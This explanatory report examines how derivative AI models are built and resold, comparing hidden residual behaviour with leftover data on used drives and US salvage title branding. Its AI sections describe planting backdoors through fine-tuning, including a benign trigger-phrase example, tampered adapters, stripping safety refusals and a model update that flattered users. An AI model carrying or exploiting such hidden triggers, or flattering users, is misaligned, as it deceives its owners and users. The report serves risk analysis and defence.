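# Provenance and Hidden Residual Behaviour in Resold and Derivative AI Models

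## How AI models are copied, changed and passed on

The AI model behind a chatbot is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the model produces useful output, and they then determine how it responds to users. The program that runs the model is short by comparison, and many models share the same one, so models differ mostly in their weights.

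Some developers keep their models' weights private, while others publish them, which makes the model "open-weight". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. Anyone who downloads a published weight file can open it with ordinary software, alter the numbers and save them again, and the new file will run much as the old one did. They can then rename it and upload it to Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, which hosts more than two million models according to Longpre, Akiki and colleagues' *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). A licence may forbid some of this, but it cannot physically prevent it.

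The original developer also cannot take back a model once others have downloaded its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over three million times a month, because the copies are on other people's machines.

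### Ways of making a new model from an old one

A base model, or parent, is the model whose weights someone starts from. A derivative model is one made by changing, combining or imitating existing models. Five methods are common, and they affect the weights in quite different ways.

Full fine-tuning trains a model further on new data and can change every weight. It turns each table of weights, W₀, into W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW holds a separate correction for each number in the table. The resulting model has one parent and takes up as much space as that parent. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small language models on a question-answering task and found that the weights changed by only 0.06–0.11% of their overall size. A derivative can have almost the same weights as its parent and still do something the parent never did.

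Storing a full copy of a model for every purpose takes a lot of space. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by freezing the original weights, W₀, and learning the correction as the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W₀ + BA. In GPT-3, the largest model used in the paper, a square matrix 12,288 numbers wide has about 151 million entries. If the thin side is 4 numbers wide, B and A have 98,304 entries between them. Across the whole model, this cut the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

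Such a small add-on file is called an adapter. It does nothing without its base, so a model in this form has one parent but two files, which may come from different people. The owner can also add BA into W₀, which produces a file of the same size and shape as the original, with no visible sign of the merge. Someone who still has the adapter can subtract it to recover W₀, but the combined file alone is not enough.

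Merging needs no training. In its simplest form, it averages the weights of two or more models position by position, so a weight of 0.30 in one model and 0.50 in the other becomes 0.40. If two models are fine-tuned from the same base weights W₀, with corrections Δ₁ and Δ₂, their average is W₀ + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂, so the new model contains both sets of changes at half strength. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that the models must have the same arrangement of layers for their positions to correspond. Simple averaging also works far better when the models share an ancestor. The internal units of a network have no natural order, so two models with separate origins may do the same job with their units in different places, and averaging them then mixes unrelated parts. A merged model therefore derives from several models, which usually share an ancestor.

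Quantisation stores each weight at lower precision. In NVIDIA's formula, a program divides the weight by a step size, adds an offset if the format uses one, rounds to a whole number and clips anything out of range. With a step of 0.01 and no offset, a weight of 0.237 becomes 24, which the model later reads as 0.24. All other weights between 0.235 and 0.245 also become 0.24. Going from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers shrinks the file to roughly a quarter of its size, according to Hugging Face's *Quantization concepts*. A quantised model is made from a single original model, normally without any intention of changing its behaviour.

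Still, rounding may not be negligible compared with a fine-tune. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) reports an error of about 0.1–0.3% each time an adapter was added to a model and the result was rounded to 4 bits. That looks low for a format with only sixteen possible levels, but it is still about as large as the whole change in Khilar's fine-tunes, or larger. This does not show that rounding undoes training, because the models were different and rounding errors scatter while a fine-tune's changes work together. But test results from the full-precision model may not hold for the compressed one.

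In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on a large number of answers from another, the teacher, without copying the teacher's weights. Because the method needs only outputs, it also works when the teacher's weights are private. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, lists six students. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning existing Qwen models from Alibaba and Llama models from Meta for two or three passes over 800,000 training samples, which the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes as a transfer of R1's outputs into those models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B thus has two parents, a Qwen model that supplied its starting weights and R1, its teacher. Records can easily omit the teacher, because Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation provides four labels for how a model relates to its base (fine-tune, adapter, merge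 and quantised) and none for distillation.

A model can go through several of these steps in succession. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the family trees that uploaders declare on Hugging Face. The tree that starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 147 models over five generations. Eighteen derive directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by quantisation. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have descendants of their own. A buyer near the bottom of such a tree gets a model that several other parties have changed since IBM released it.

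Many people get AI models from someone other than the original developer. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the uploader with the most downloads was lmstudio-community, a group that posts compressed copies of other developers' models. It had 16.4% of the total, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek.

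### Three routes to a buyer

A buyer may get a model as a file, inside a finished product, or as paid access over the internet, and what the buyer can find out about the model depends heavily on how they get it.

A buyer who receives the model as a file has its weights. They can compare these with the weights of other models, run as many tests as they like in private, and train the model further. They also inherit the model's flaws and are responsible for noticing and installing any fix the developer later publishes.

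Someone who buys a product, such as a chatbot app or a writing tool, sees only what the whole product does. Its maker may have given the model standing instructions or put a filter on its answers. If the product refuses a question, the buyer cannot easily tell whether the refusal comes from the model's weights or from something the maker added.

Buyers usually get paid access through an API, a remote interface that lets their software send requests and receive outputs, but not the model's weights. A buyer can test the model with thousands of scripted questions overnight, but the seller can still replace it afterwards. Some sellers also let customers fine-tune models through the API (the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example), so customers can create a derivative without having the original model's weights.

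One model can go through all three routes in turn. For example, a firm might download a model file, fine-tune the model and sell API access to the result, and a second firm might use that API in an app. The app's users are then two steps removed from anyone who could look at the weights.

### Where leftover behaviour comes from

Residual behaviour is behaviour from an earlier stage of a model's life that remains after later changes. If someone put it there deliberately, it is an implanted behaviour. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification, in several jurisdictions, which makes it easier for a single participant to introduce something harmful. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a low-effort way to do this, in which an attacker posts a tampered adapter on a sharing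 site and waits for others to download it and add it to their models.

Other leftover behaviours reflect a developer's policy that a later owner does not want. Developers commonly train their models to refuse certain requests. The developer regards these refusals as a safeguard, but a novelist or security researcher running the model may find them a nuisance, and a criminal may find them an obstacle. Demand for removing them is considerable. In *Can open weight models ever be safe*, the Centre for Future Generations reports thousands of "uncensored" variants on Hugging Face.

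The remaining source is accident. OpenAI, for example, did not intend GPT-4o to flatter its users. Li and colleagues found in their experiments that harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safety training, so an owner who only wanted a better customer-service assistant may unknowingly pass on a model that refuses less often than it used to.

These distinctions concern what people intended. The model file contains only weights, and nothing in it marks a behaviour as planted or accidental. The practical difference is whether the next owner knows what the behaviour is. An owner who dislikes a refusal can retrain the model, then ask the same question again to check whether it still refuses. This kind of removal is often easy, and the UK AI Security Institute reports that a few dozen training examples can undo even safeguards built to resist tampering. An owner who does not know what the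 unwanted behaviour is does not know which questions to test.

### A backdoor in miniature

A backdoor is an implanted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger is often a word or phrase, but Li and colleagues also list topics, long text templates and cues that work across languages.

Khilar built a harmless example of a model with a hidden behaviour. The model answers questions about capital cities, and users often add their own guess. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model correctly answers Lima. If the same question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user and answers Quito.

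Suppose a tester who knows the phrase writes 100 such questions, each with a wrong guess, and puts the phrase before each one. If the model adopts the wrong guess 98 times, its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the backdoor behaviour appears, is 98%. The tester then runs 100 questions without the phrase. If the model answers 88 correctly, its accuracy on ordinary questions is 88%. Testing an untouched model with the phrase is also useful, because if that model adopts the wrong guess 10 times in 100, not all 98 can be attributed to the backdoor. Khilar used 96 questions of each kind. The working backdoors had attack success rates near 100%, while ordinary accuracy stayed at about 88%.

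A tester who doesn't know the phrase has only the ordinary questions to go on, and the model scores 88% on those, just as a model without the backdoor would. Asking ten thousand more ordinary questions would not help. Guessing the phrase at random would take too long. The model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words), and "Quartz ledger:" takes up four of them, so there are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences. Trying them all at a million guesses a second would take about 185,000 years. Real searches use better methods, and a near miss may sometimes trigger the backdoor too, but the searcher still needs a starting point.

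A trigger that occurs in normal use is only slightly easier to find by chance. If the trigger is a topic that comes up in one conversation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), but some of the model's millions of users would encounter it every day.

Khilar reviews mathematical results showing that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights will find. These results assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, so they do not cover backdoors installed by fine-tuning on doctored examples, as in the capital-city model.

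### Two questions for the next owner

Anyone who takes over a model needs to know how people can record what earlier holders did to it and check that record. They also need to know whether wiping or retraining the model reliably removes behaviour that an earlier holder left in it.

Developers have published little that helps establish a model's history. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for sixteen prominent open-weight models and model families, and found no mention of any technique for tracing a model's provenance, meaning where it came from and who changed it. But even a perfect history would not prove a model clean. A complete and truthful record of the capital-city model would include its base, the date of the fine-tuning, the person responsible and the dataset. The model would still have the backdoor, because one training example in eight contained the phrase. To discover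 this from the record, a reader would have to go through the data and understand what those examples were for. Often the data is not available. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. The record might also list a later round of training meant to clean the model, but backdoors can survive such training, so the entry would not prove that the backdoor had been removed.

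Passing a test would not prove a model's history, even if the test covered every possible input. Song and Zheng explain that reordering the units inside a layer, and the connections on either side to match, changes the numbers in the file but not the model's behaviour. A layer of only ten units allows 3,628,800 orderings, and real layers have thousands of units. A distilled student model may also answer much as its teacher does, even though its weights descend from another company's model. A buyer could therefore test a model extensively without discovering that the seller had lied about where it came from.

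## Used storage drives: what surveys found after sellers wiped them

People who trade used storage drives have faced a version of both questions for decades. A second-hand drive may still hold its last owner's files, and the buyer usually has only the seller's word that it is empty. Data remanence is data that remains recoverable after an attempt to delete it. Researchers measure it by buying used drives and looking at what is on them.

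### The first surveys

In August 1998, Simson Garfinkel bought ten used computers from a shop. The first, he recounts in *Remembrance of Data Passed* (Garfinkel, 2004), had been a law firm's file server and still held client documents. Files on the next four included a database of mental health patients and the draft of a novel. News stories about such finds were rare, perhaps because most sellers wiped their drives properly, because the finds were too common to be news, or because sellers wiped drives badly and few buyers noticed.

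Garfinkel and a fellow student, Abhi Shelat, bought 158 used drives from eBay and other sources for less than $1,000 in total and published their results in 2003. According to MIT News' *MIT researchers uncover mountains of private data on discarded computers*, 129 of the drives worked. Sellers had made little or no attempt to erase 28 of these, and only 12 were properly clean. Pope's Associated Press report, *'Sanitized' hard drives prove data trove* (2003), adds that 69 of the working drives had recoverable files and 49 held significant personal information. One drive, which a previous owner had formatted, contained more than 5,000 credit card numbers.

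The study supported the third explanation. About 45% of the disks appeared to have no files, and a computer could not open them normally, but special tools could still read the data. Garfinkel describes a $5 drive that showed only three system files. After copying its entire contents, Garfinkel found that just 6% of the drive was blank. The rest included what looked like medical information.

By January 2004 the collection had grown to 235 drives, of which Garfinkel could copy 176. Eleven contained only zeros, and another 22 were blank apart from formatting structures. A dealer that wiped one drive had not always wiped the others. One Californian shop supplied a fully zeroed drive along with 30 other working drives that nobody had sanitised.

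Garfinkel also traced some of the former owners to learn what had gone wrong. A Chicago bank had hired a contractor to upgrade its cash machines, which had hired a subcontractor. The bank and the contractor both assumed that someone would wipe the disks, but the contract did not specify how, and one disk reached Garfinkel with a year of transactions on it. An electronics manufacturer had a policy of clearing its drives, but its staff had apparently just used the FORMAT command. A woman's son had taken her computer to a recycler, which charged $10 to recycle the drive and then sold it to Garfinkel for $5 with her will still on it. The last of the main causes Garfinkel lists is that nobody had verified the wiping.

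### Later surveys and who paid for them

In 2018, the University of Hertfordshire surveyed 200 used hard drives for Comparitech, a website that publishes consumer guides. Half came from the United States and half from Britain, and all were bought online, in second-hand shops or at auctions. Researchers recovered data from 59% of them. Sellers had formatted some of these drives (26% of all 200), deleted the files on others (17%) and apparently done nothing to the rest (16%).

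Comparitech compared these results with a similar study from 2007 and described a growing problem. The last column below is a further calculation that excludes unreadable drives.

| Year | Data recoverable | Properly wiped | Unreadable | Recoverable, as a share of readable drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 38% | 24% | 39% | 38 ÷ (38 + 24) ≈ 61% |
| 2018 | 59% | 26% | 16% | 59 ÷ (59 + 26) ≈ 69% |

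(The first three figures in each row add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Among readable drives, the share with data rose by 8 percentage points rather than 21. Most of the apparent rise comes from the fall in unreadable drives, which may or may not have held data. If they all did, the share with data would be 77% in 2007 and 75% in 2018. The 8-point rise could also partly reflect chance. The 2018 survey had about 169 readable drives, so its 69% has a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way, and the 2007 figure has its own margin. The two surveys are therefore weak evidence that sellers became more careless, though they do suggest that a decade of public warnings made little difference.

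The best-known survey came from Blancco, which sells data-erasure software, and Ontrack, which sells data recovery, so both had a commercial interest in the subject. In 2019 they examined 159 hard drives and solid-state drives from eBay sellers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Finland. Dark Reading's *Sensitive Data Lingers on Used Storage Drives Sold Online* (2019) notes that when the companies asked about wiping, every seller claimed to have erased everything. Ontrack's *42% of used drives sold online are holding sensitive data* (2022) reports that 42% of the drives, or about 67, held sensitive data and 15% held personally identifiable information. One drive had belonged to a software developer with a high-level government security clearance and contained scans of family passports and birth certificates.

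The recovered passports are real, but the companies' interest affected the sample. They excluded drives wiped with Blancco's own products, which probably removed some of the cleanest drives on the market and raised the 42% figure. This exclusion also means the survey cannot show whether Blancco's software works better than other methods. The 42% is not directly comparable with Hertfordshire's 59%, which counted any recoverable data, sensitive or not.

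Estimates of how often sellers wipe devices properly vary a good deal. Garfinkel and Shelat's 12 clean drives were about 9% of the working ones, and Hertfordshire's figure for 2018 was 26%. A consultant at the security company Rapid7, also cited by Dark Reading, bought devices from refurbishing and donation businesses in Wisconsin and found that 3% had been properly wiped. These samples came from different sellers and kinds of device, so they don't establish a single failure rate.

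Unlike these researchers, ordinary buyers mostly don't look for data with specialist tools, according to *Security and Privacy with Second-Hand Storage Devices*, a 2024 paper by Salehzadeh Niksirat, Korka and colleagues. They surveyed 46 people who had bought used storage devices through Switzerland's largest second-hand platform. Nearly a third had not checked for data, 70% had formatted the device, and none seemed to have used forensic tools. The sample is small, and a buyer with bad intentions might not admit to them in a survey. Still, the results suggest that most leftover data goes unseen, though formatting may leave it there for a later owner to find. The paper also cites researchers who recovered old data from USB sticks sold as new, whose buyers did not know that the manufacturers had reused memory chips.

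### Why deleting and formatting fail

A hard drive stores data in small numbered sectors, typically 512 bytes each on the drives in Garfinkel's study. A separate directory lists each file's name and starting sector. Suppose a drive holds two secret files, one starting at sector 7 and the other at sector 14. Deleting them replaces the first character of each name in the directory, which marks the space as free, but leaves the contents in place. If the owner then copies a song to the drive, it may land at sector 7 and overwrite part of the first file. The rest of that file and all of the second are still on the drive, and a simple "undelete" program can find the second from what remains of its directory entry.

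Formatting replaces the directory and the table that links each file's sectors together, so the drive looks empty. On a 10-gigabyte drive with about 20 million sectors, Garfinkel found that the FORMAT command wrote to 21,541 of them, or 0.11%. The command displayed a warning that all data on the drive would be lost, but it left most sectors unchanged, only reading them to check that they still worked. Some dealers relied on FDISK, a program for dividing a drive into partitions, which wrote to 0.01%. On newer systems, a seller who says they formatted a drive may have used a quick format, which replaces only the index, or a full format, which Comparitech recommends for wiping a hard drive.

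Access permissions do not protect the data once the drive has left its computer. In a passage that InterPARES Trust quotes from their 2003 paper, Garfinkel and Shelat explain that a second computer can read the drive and ignore the restrictions the first one enforced.

Overwriting every sector works on a hard drive. Garfinkel thought that nobody except perhaps secret government agencies could recover overwritten data. In 2011, Wei, Grupp and colleagues wrote in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* that they knew of no public demonstration of bulk data recovery from a hard drive overwritten this way.

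### Why flash drives keep extra copies

Solid-state drives and USB sticks store data in flash chips, which cannot overwrite data in place. A chip writes one page at a time but can only erase a whole block, typically 64 to 256 pages. When a computer saves a new version of a file, the drive's controller therefore writes it to an empty page and updates an internal map to point to the new copy. The old copy stays on the chip until the controller erases its block. If a program tries to overwrite a file with zeros, the controller writes the zeros to other pages in the same way.

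The drives that Wei and colleagues tested also had 6–25% more storage than advertised, and the computer could not directly access the extra space. The researchers saved 1,000 small files on one drive, took it apart and found up to 16 old copies of some files. Their equipment for reading the chips cost $1,000, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost $200.

Researchers tested erasure methods by filling drives with a recognisable pattern, running each method and then searching the chips for remaining data. They tested built-in erase commands on twelve drives. Eight supported the standard command, but one of those encrypted its contents, so the researchers could not check the result. Of the other seven, four erased reliably. Two worked only under certain conditions, though they returned an error when they failed. The last returned a success message even though all its data remained,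 and a computer could still open its file system.

Overwriting a whole drive twice was usually enough, but one drive still had about 1% of its data after twenty passes. Erasing a single file was much less reliable. None of the 13 published methods the researchers tried, including several government standards, worked every time, and the worst result on a solid-state drive left about three-quarters of the file. Strong magnetic fields, which destroy the data on a hard drive, had no effect on the flash chips.

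These drives are now more than fifteen years old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about today's products. However, the design that causes the problem is still in use, and current official guidance still includes a warning about it.

### What the American standard asks for

That guidance is Special Publication 800-88 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many private companies follow it voluntarily. The current version, Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), replaced a 2014 edition in September. NIST defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so the right method depends on how hard someone might try to recover the data.

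Chandramouli and Hibbard set out three methods in the public draft of July 2025 and kept them in the final version: clearing, purging and destroying. To clear a drive, its owner overwrites everything that a user can reach, or resets the device to its factory state if overwriting is impossible. This protects the data from someone with ordinary software. Purging should prevent even a well-equipped laboratory from recovering the data, and may leave the drive reusable. It often uses the drive's own erase commands, which can reach areas that normal overwriting misses. If the drive has encrypted its data from the start, the owner can purge it in under a second by erasing the key, provided that no copy of the key survives elsewhere. Destroying a drive, for example by melting or burning it, ensures that nobody can recover the data or use the drive again. Connolly's article for Blancco, *NIST 800-88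 Rev.2*, quotes the final version's preference for purging over clearing whenever possible.

After the operation, verification establishes whether it finished as planned, and validation establishes whether the result is good enough for the data in question. Running a magnetic eraser on a solid-state drive could pass verification but should fail validation, because the eraser works normally while the data survives. Staff then complete a certificate with the drive's serial number, the method and tool, and the name and signature of the person who checked the work. Each certificate covers one drive. According to the draft, certificates cannot show that an organisation wiped every drive it owned unless it also tracked the drives from the day they arrived.

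Neither check normally involves looking for leftover data. The draft says elaborate sampling of a drive's contents is unnecessary after clearing or purging, unless the organisation requires it. *NIST SP 800-88 Guidelines for Media Sanitization Explained* (2021, updated September 2026), by the wiping-software company Jetico, says the same of the final version. Verification usually means reading the tool's completion status and looking for errors. The drive that falsely signalled success in Wei and colleagues' tests could have passed that step. The draft acknowledges that using built-in commands means trusting the manufacturer, and it advises buyers to ask for evidence that the commands work.

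### How far the comparison with AI models goes

For someone buying a model, the most useful finding is that sellers can sincerely believe they have erased data that is still there. Many drive sellers had tried to erase their data but used a command that did less than its name suggested. A model's owner can make a similar mistake by fine-tuning the model until an unwanted answer stops appearing, then assuming that whatever produced the answer is gone. R1 1776 is a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove Chinese state censorship, but the censorship returned when the model was compressed. In the flash tests, methods that worked on hard drives failed on devices that looked the same to the computer. A cleaning method that works on one model may likewise fail on another.

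Files left on a used drive do harm only if someone looks for them, and the main victim is usually the previous owner. Behaviour left in a model can operate whenever the model runs, and it affects the new owner and the model's users even if they never look for it. Malware on a used drive is a closer parallel, but a cautious buyer can deal with it by wiping the whole drive before use.

A drive still works after it is wiped, but a model cannot work without its weights. If the original base model is public, the buyer can download it and start again, but this discards the changes that made the derivative worth buying. Cleaning a model while keeping its abilities is therefore more like erasing a single file from a drive, which all 13 methods failed to do on flash drives. In its draft guidance, NIST prefers wiping a whole device because it is hard to be sure that sensitive data has not spread beyond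 the part being erased.

Checking the result is even harder. A file on a drive has an address, even if only the drive's controller knows it, and Wei and colleagues could search every chip for a pattern they had written themselves. Anyone with a model file can also read every weight in it, but a behaviour depends on many weights together and has no single address. There is no agreed test that turns the weights into a list of everything the model will do. A tester can only try inputs and inspect the weights for clues, so it is hard to tell whether an attempt to remove an unknown backdoor has worked.

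## Salvage titles: how a damaged car's history follows it

Used drives are usually sold with no record of their history, but a used car in the United States comes with a title, the state document that proves who owns it. The title may carry a brand, an official label such as "salvage", "flood" or "rebuilt", from which later buyers can learn about damage that a good repair has hidden.

### Why a hidden history hurts honest sellers

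In *The Market for "Lemons"*, George Akerlof (1970) worked out what can happen when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. In a dollar version of his example, owners value their cars at anywhere from $0 to $20,000, spread evenly, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. A car that its owner values at $10,000 is worth $15,000 to a buyer, so both would gain from a sale at $12,000.

Buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer a single price based on the average. If every car were for sale, the average one would be worth $15,000 to a buyer. But at that price, owners who value their cars at more than $15,000 keep them. The cars still on sale are worth $7,500 on average to their owners and $11,250 to a buyer, so buyers cut their offer to $11,250. More owners then withdraw, and the average falls again. Each round cuts the price by a quarter, and after ten cuts it is about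 $845.

No price can sustain trade, because at any price p, the average car on sale is worth p/2 to its owner and 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer. A buyer who paid p would therefore lose money on average. No cars sell, although every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner. The lost gain from trade averages $5,000 a car.

This complete collapse depends on how much more buyers value cars than owners do. If buyers valued them at two and a half times what owners did, the average car would be worth 1.25p to them and trade would continue. Akerlof chose used cars because they were easy to understand, not for realism. Real used cars do sell, but a milder version of the result still applies, because a buyer who cannot rule out a repaired wreck will pay less for every car, including those that were never damaged. Akerlof therefore counts the loss of honest trade as part of the cost of dishonesty,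 along with what cheated buyers lose.

In Akerlof's model, the problem arises because sellers know more than buyers about each car. The market works normally when both are equally unsure. A history record can therefore help even if it is incomplete, as long as it narrows the gap between what sellers and buyers know.

### One written-off car, step by step

Suppose a flood damages a three-year-old car in Virginia. The car was worth $16,000 before the flood, repairs would cost $13,000, and it would sell for $5,000 unrepaired. The insurer can pay for the repairs, or it can pay the owner $16,000 and sell the damaged car for $5,000, for a net cost of $11,000. The second option is cheaper, so the insurer declares the car a total loss.

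Insurers decide whether to write off a car on financial grounds, but their methods differ, and some use proprietary software. The Virginia Department of Motor Vehicles' *Salvage Study* (2019) records one participant's joke that an insurer might write off a 2002 Cavalier for running out of petrol.

Because the car is fairly new, Virginia law requires the insurer to apply for a salvage certificate. The state cancels the title and registration, and nobody may drive the car on public roads until it has a new title.

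The insurer must also report the car to the National Motor Vehicle Title Information System (NMVTIS), which the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) runs under US Department of Justice supervision. The report includes the car's 17-character vehicle identification number (VIN), the date, and the names of the previous and current owners. The Department of Justice's *For Insurance Carriers* encourages insurers to give the reason for the write-off but does not require it, so the insurer's entry may not mention the flood.

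A rebuilder buys the wreck at a salvage auction, dries it out and repairs it. Virginia then requires an ordinary safety inspection and a separate $125 examination, in which an officer looks for stolen parts but does not certify that the car is safe. If the car passes both, Virginia issues a title permanently branded "rebuilt".

The rebuilder sells the car to someone in another state, who applies for a title there. Officials must check NMVTIS before they issue a permanent title. When a branded car arrives in Virginia, officials put the nearest Virginia brand on the new title. If Virginia has no equivalent, as with the methamphetamine brand used in other states, they note on the title that the car carries another state's brand. Federal law does not require every state to carry brands over. The Department of Justice's *For States* explains that the receiving state's laws determine the branding,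 and that officials who find an insurer's report on a car with a clean title need not act on it.

Finally, a later buyer can buy a history report by entering the VIN on an approved website. The report lists the latest mileage reading, every brand that any state has reported, and any total-loss or salvage reports. The Wyoming Department of Transportation's *NMVTIS Manual*, which dates from the system's early years, puts the price at about $2 to $7.

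### Who must report, and what they may leave out

Congress created these duties in the Anti-Car Theft Act of 1992, but insurers and salvage businesses did not have to report until March 2009, after the Department of Justice (2009) issued a rule putting their part into effect. The Department's *Who Reports to NMVTIS?* lists three reporting groups.

| Who reports | What they report | How often | What they may leave out |
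|---|---|---|---|
| State titling agencies | Titles and all brands on them | At least every 24 hours | Damage that their own laws do not brand |
| Insurers | Junk, salvage and total-loss cars | Monthly | Cars older than the current and four previous model years |
| Junk yards, salvage yards and salvage auctions | Cars received, who supplied them and what became of them | Monthly | Everything, if they handle fewer than five salvage cars a year |

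The age limit for insurers leaves a large gap, since the average car on the road is eleven years old, according to LKQ, a car-parts company that took part in Virginia's study. But insurers often report older cars anyway. A representative of an auction company picked one older car with a clean title from each of its Virginia branches and ordered history reports, which correctly showed that insurers had written the cars off. The sample was small and the company had an interest in the outcome, but the reports show that a car can have both a clean title and a total-loss record.

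Some damage is never reported to an insurer. If the owner is uninsured, Virginia relies on that owner to declare the car salvage. Because insurers report monthly, a car can also be resold before the insurer's entry appears.

The entries can be wrong or incomplete. When the Virginia Department of Motor Vehicles obtained NMVTIS data on the state's cars, its analyst found one that had apparently been crushed twice, in December 2015 and August 2017. The department concluded that such inconsistencies would make any analysis unreliable. Nationally, 38% of the vehicles that insurers and salvage businesses reported in the year to September 2024 had no final outcome on record, according to AAMVA's *National Motor Vehicle Title Information System 2024 Annual Report*.

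Businesses that fail to report risk a penalty of $1,000 per violation, yet some do not know they have to. In AAMVA's report, Corporal Nate Bradley of the Missouri State Highway Patrol describes a $156 million scrap-metal theft case involving a business that should have reported every car it destroyed but did not know what NMVTIS was. In May 2024 the Bureau of Justice Assistance (2024), the Justice Department office that oversees NMVTIS, wrote that it was reviewing businesses that had registered but never reported a car. AAMVA's *Now Available* (2025) announced a model law to help states enforce reporting themselves.

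### How a branded car gets a clean title

Title washing means getting a clean title for a branded car, usually by moving it to a state that does not check its history or does not use that brand. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, authorities reported truckloads of flooded cars leaving Louisiana for states as far away as the upper Midwest, according to the Wyoming Department of Transportation. Traders dried and cleaned the cars there to sell in states with no flood brand. Salt water had made the cars' electrical systems, including the airbag sensors, more likely to fail.

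The manual also cites Experian Automotive's estimate of title washing, which counted more than 185,000 titles in the first half of 2008 that had a brand in one state and then came out clean in a second. Experian sells vehicle history reports, so it benefits when buyers worry about washing. Its count may also include cars that the second state's law did not require anyone to brand, which is not fraud. The figure is also very old. In December 2008 only 13 states had built NMVTIS checks into their titling systems, whereas all 50 states and the District of Columbia now take part. The figure is reasonable evidence that brands often disappeared before states checked with one another, but weak evidence of how many disappear today.

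State laws still differ despite full participation. In Virginia, an insurer may keep a clean title for an eight-year-old car worth $6,000 that needs $5,500 of repairs, because the salvage rules bind only cars from the current and five previous model years and cars worth at least $10,000. Kentucky, Maryland and West Virginia make no distinction by age. Tennessee applies its salvage process to cars from the last ten model years worth at least $1,500, so it would cover this car but not a twelve-year-old one. If the car keeps its clean title in Virginia, an official in the next state has no brand to carry forward, even though the insurer has not lied or washed the title.

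Two Virginia bills in 2019 would have closed this gap by extending the salvage process to older cars. A majority of the state's study group, which included insurers, auctioneers, dealers, recyclers and police, recommended no change. They argued that buyers could already get history reports, and that the extra fees and delays would fall on owners of cheap cars that were often still safe to drive. The department had no record of complaints from buyers, and estimated that it would need 29 more staff if the workload doubled.

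LKQ, which had pushed for the bills, replied that a cheated buyer would pursue the dealer, not the department. Dealers in the group confirmed this, saying buyers had sued them over undisclosed write-offs, so the department's lack of complaints is poor evidence that nobody was harmed. Both sides had money at stake. Insurers and auctioneers get more for a wreck with a clean title, while LKQ buys wrecks for parts and would benefit from lower prices. AAMVA was then completing best-practice guidance on salvage vehicles, and the department acknowledged that Virginia's law might directly contradict it. The department usually supports AAMVA's recommendations, but here it sided with the study group.

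Ohio's motor vehicle bureau took a more aggressive approach, using NMVTIS reports from insurers and salvage businesses to brand titles without the owners' knowledge. Dealers sued in 2018, and the legislature suspended the practice until 2021. The practice was flawed because a total-loss report does not always mean the car was damaged. An insurer may write off a stolen car after 30 days, and the record remains even if police later find the car in perfect condition.

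### Whether disclosure has helped

By September 2024, NMVTIS held about 680 million current title records and 219 million brand records. AAMVA billed for 26 million consumer look-ups that year, up from 19 million the year before. These figures show that people use the system, but not how many of them avoided a bad car as a result.

AAMVA's own list of early benefits from NMVTIS, which the Wyoming manual reproduces, includes a 17% fall in vehicle thefts in Virginia. The list doesn't compare Virginia with states outside the system, so the fall may have had other causes. The list also includes a reduction in Indiana lawsuits from buyers whose clear titles lacked a brand. This is more relevant to damage history, but the list gives no numbers for it.

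The evidence on prices is qualitative. Participants in Virginia's study agreed that a title brand or a total-loss record lowers a car's value, and buyers who discovered one after the purchase had sued for the difference. This suggests that disclosure lowers the price of damaged cars, but it does not establish the other half of Akerlof's argument, that owners of undamaged cars get more when buyers can check.

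### Five features of a useful record

The first requirement is an identifier that survives repair. A VIN stays with a car through new paint, a new engine and a new owner, and manufacturers also mark it on major parts. A renamed model file has no such number fixed to it. Even a VIN can be replaced, however. Criminals in South Florida stole about 250 cars and gave them the VINs of other cars of the same make, model and year, so anyone who looked up one of these numbers got the accurate history of a different car.

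Someone other than the seller also has to report the damage. Large rental companies often insure themselves, so the same company owns the crashed car and decides whether to write it off. Bradley, the Missouri investigator, says some of them skip the salvage title because cars with clean titles sell for more. A Kansas City business bought three such cars, made cosmetic repairs and resold them through a large auction without disclosing the damage. The scheme came to light through NMVTIS, probably because salvage auctions have to file their own reports.

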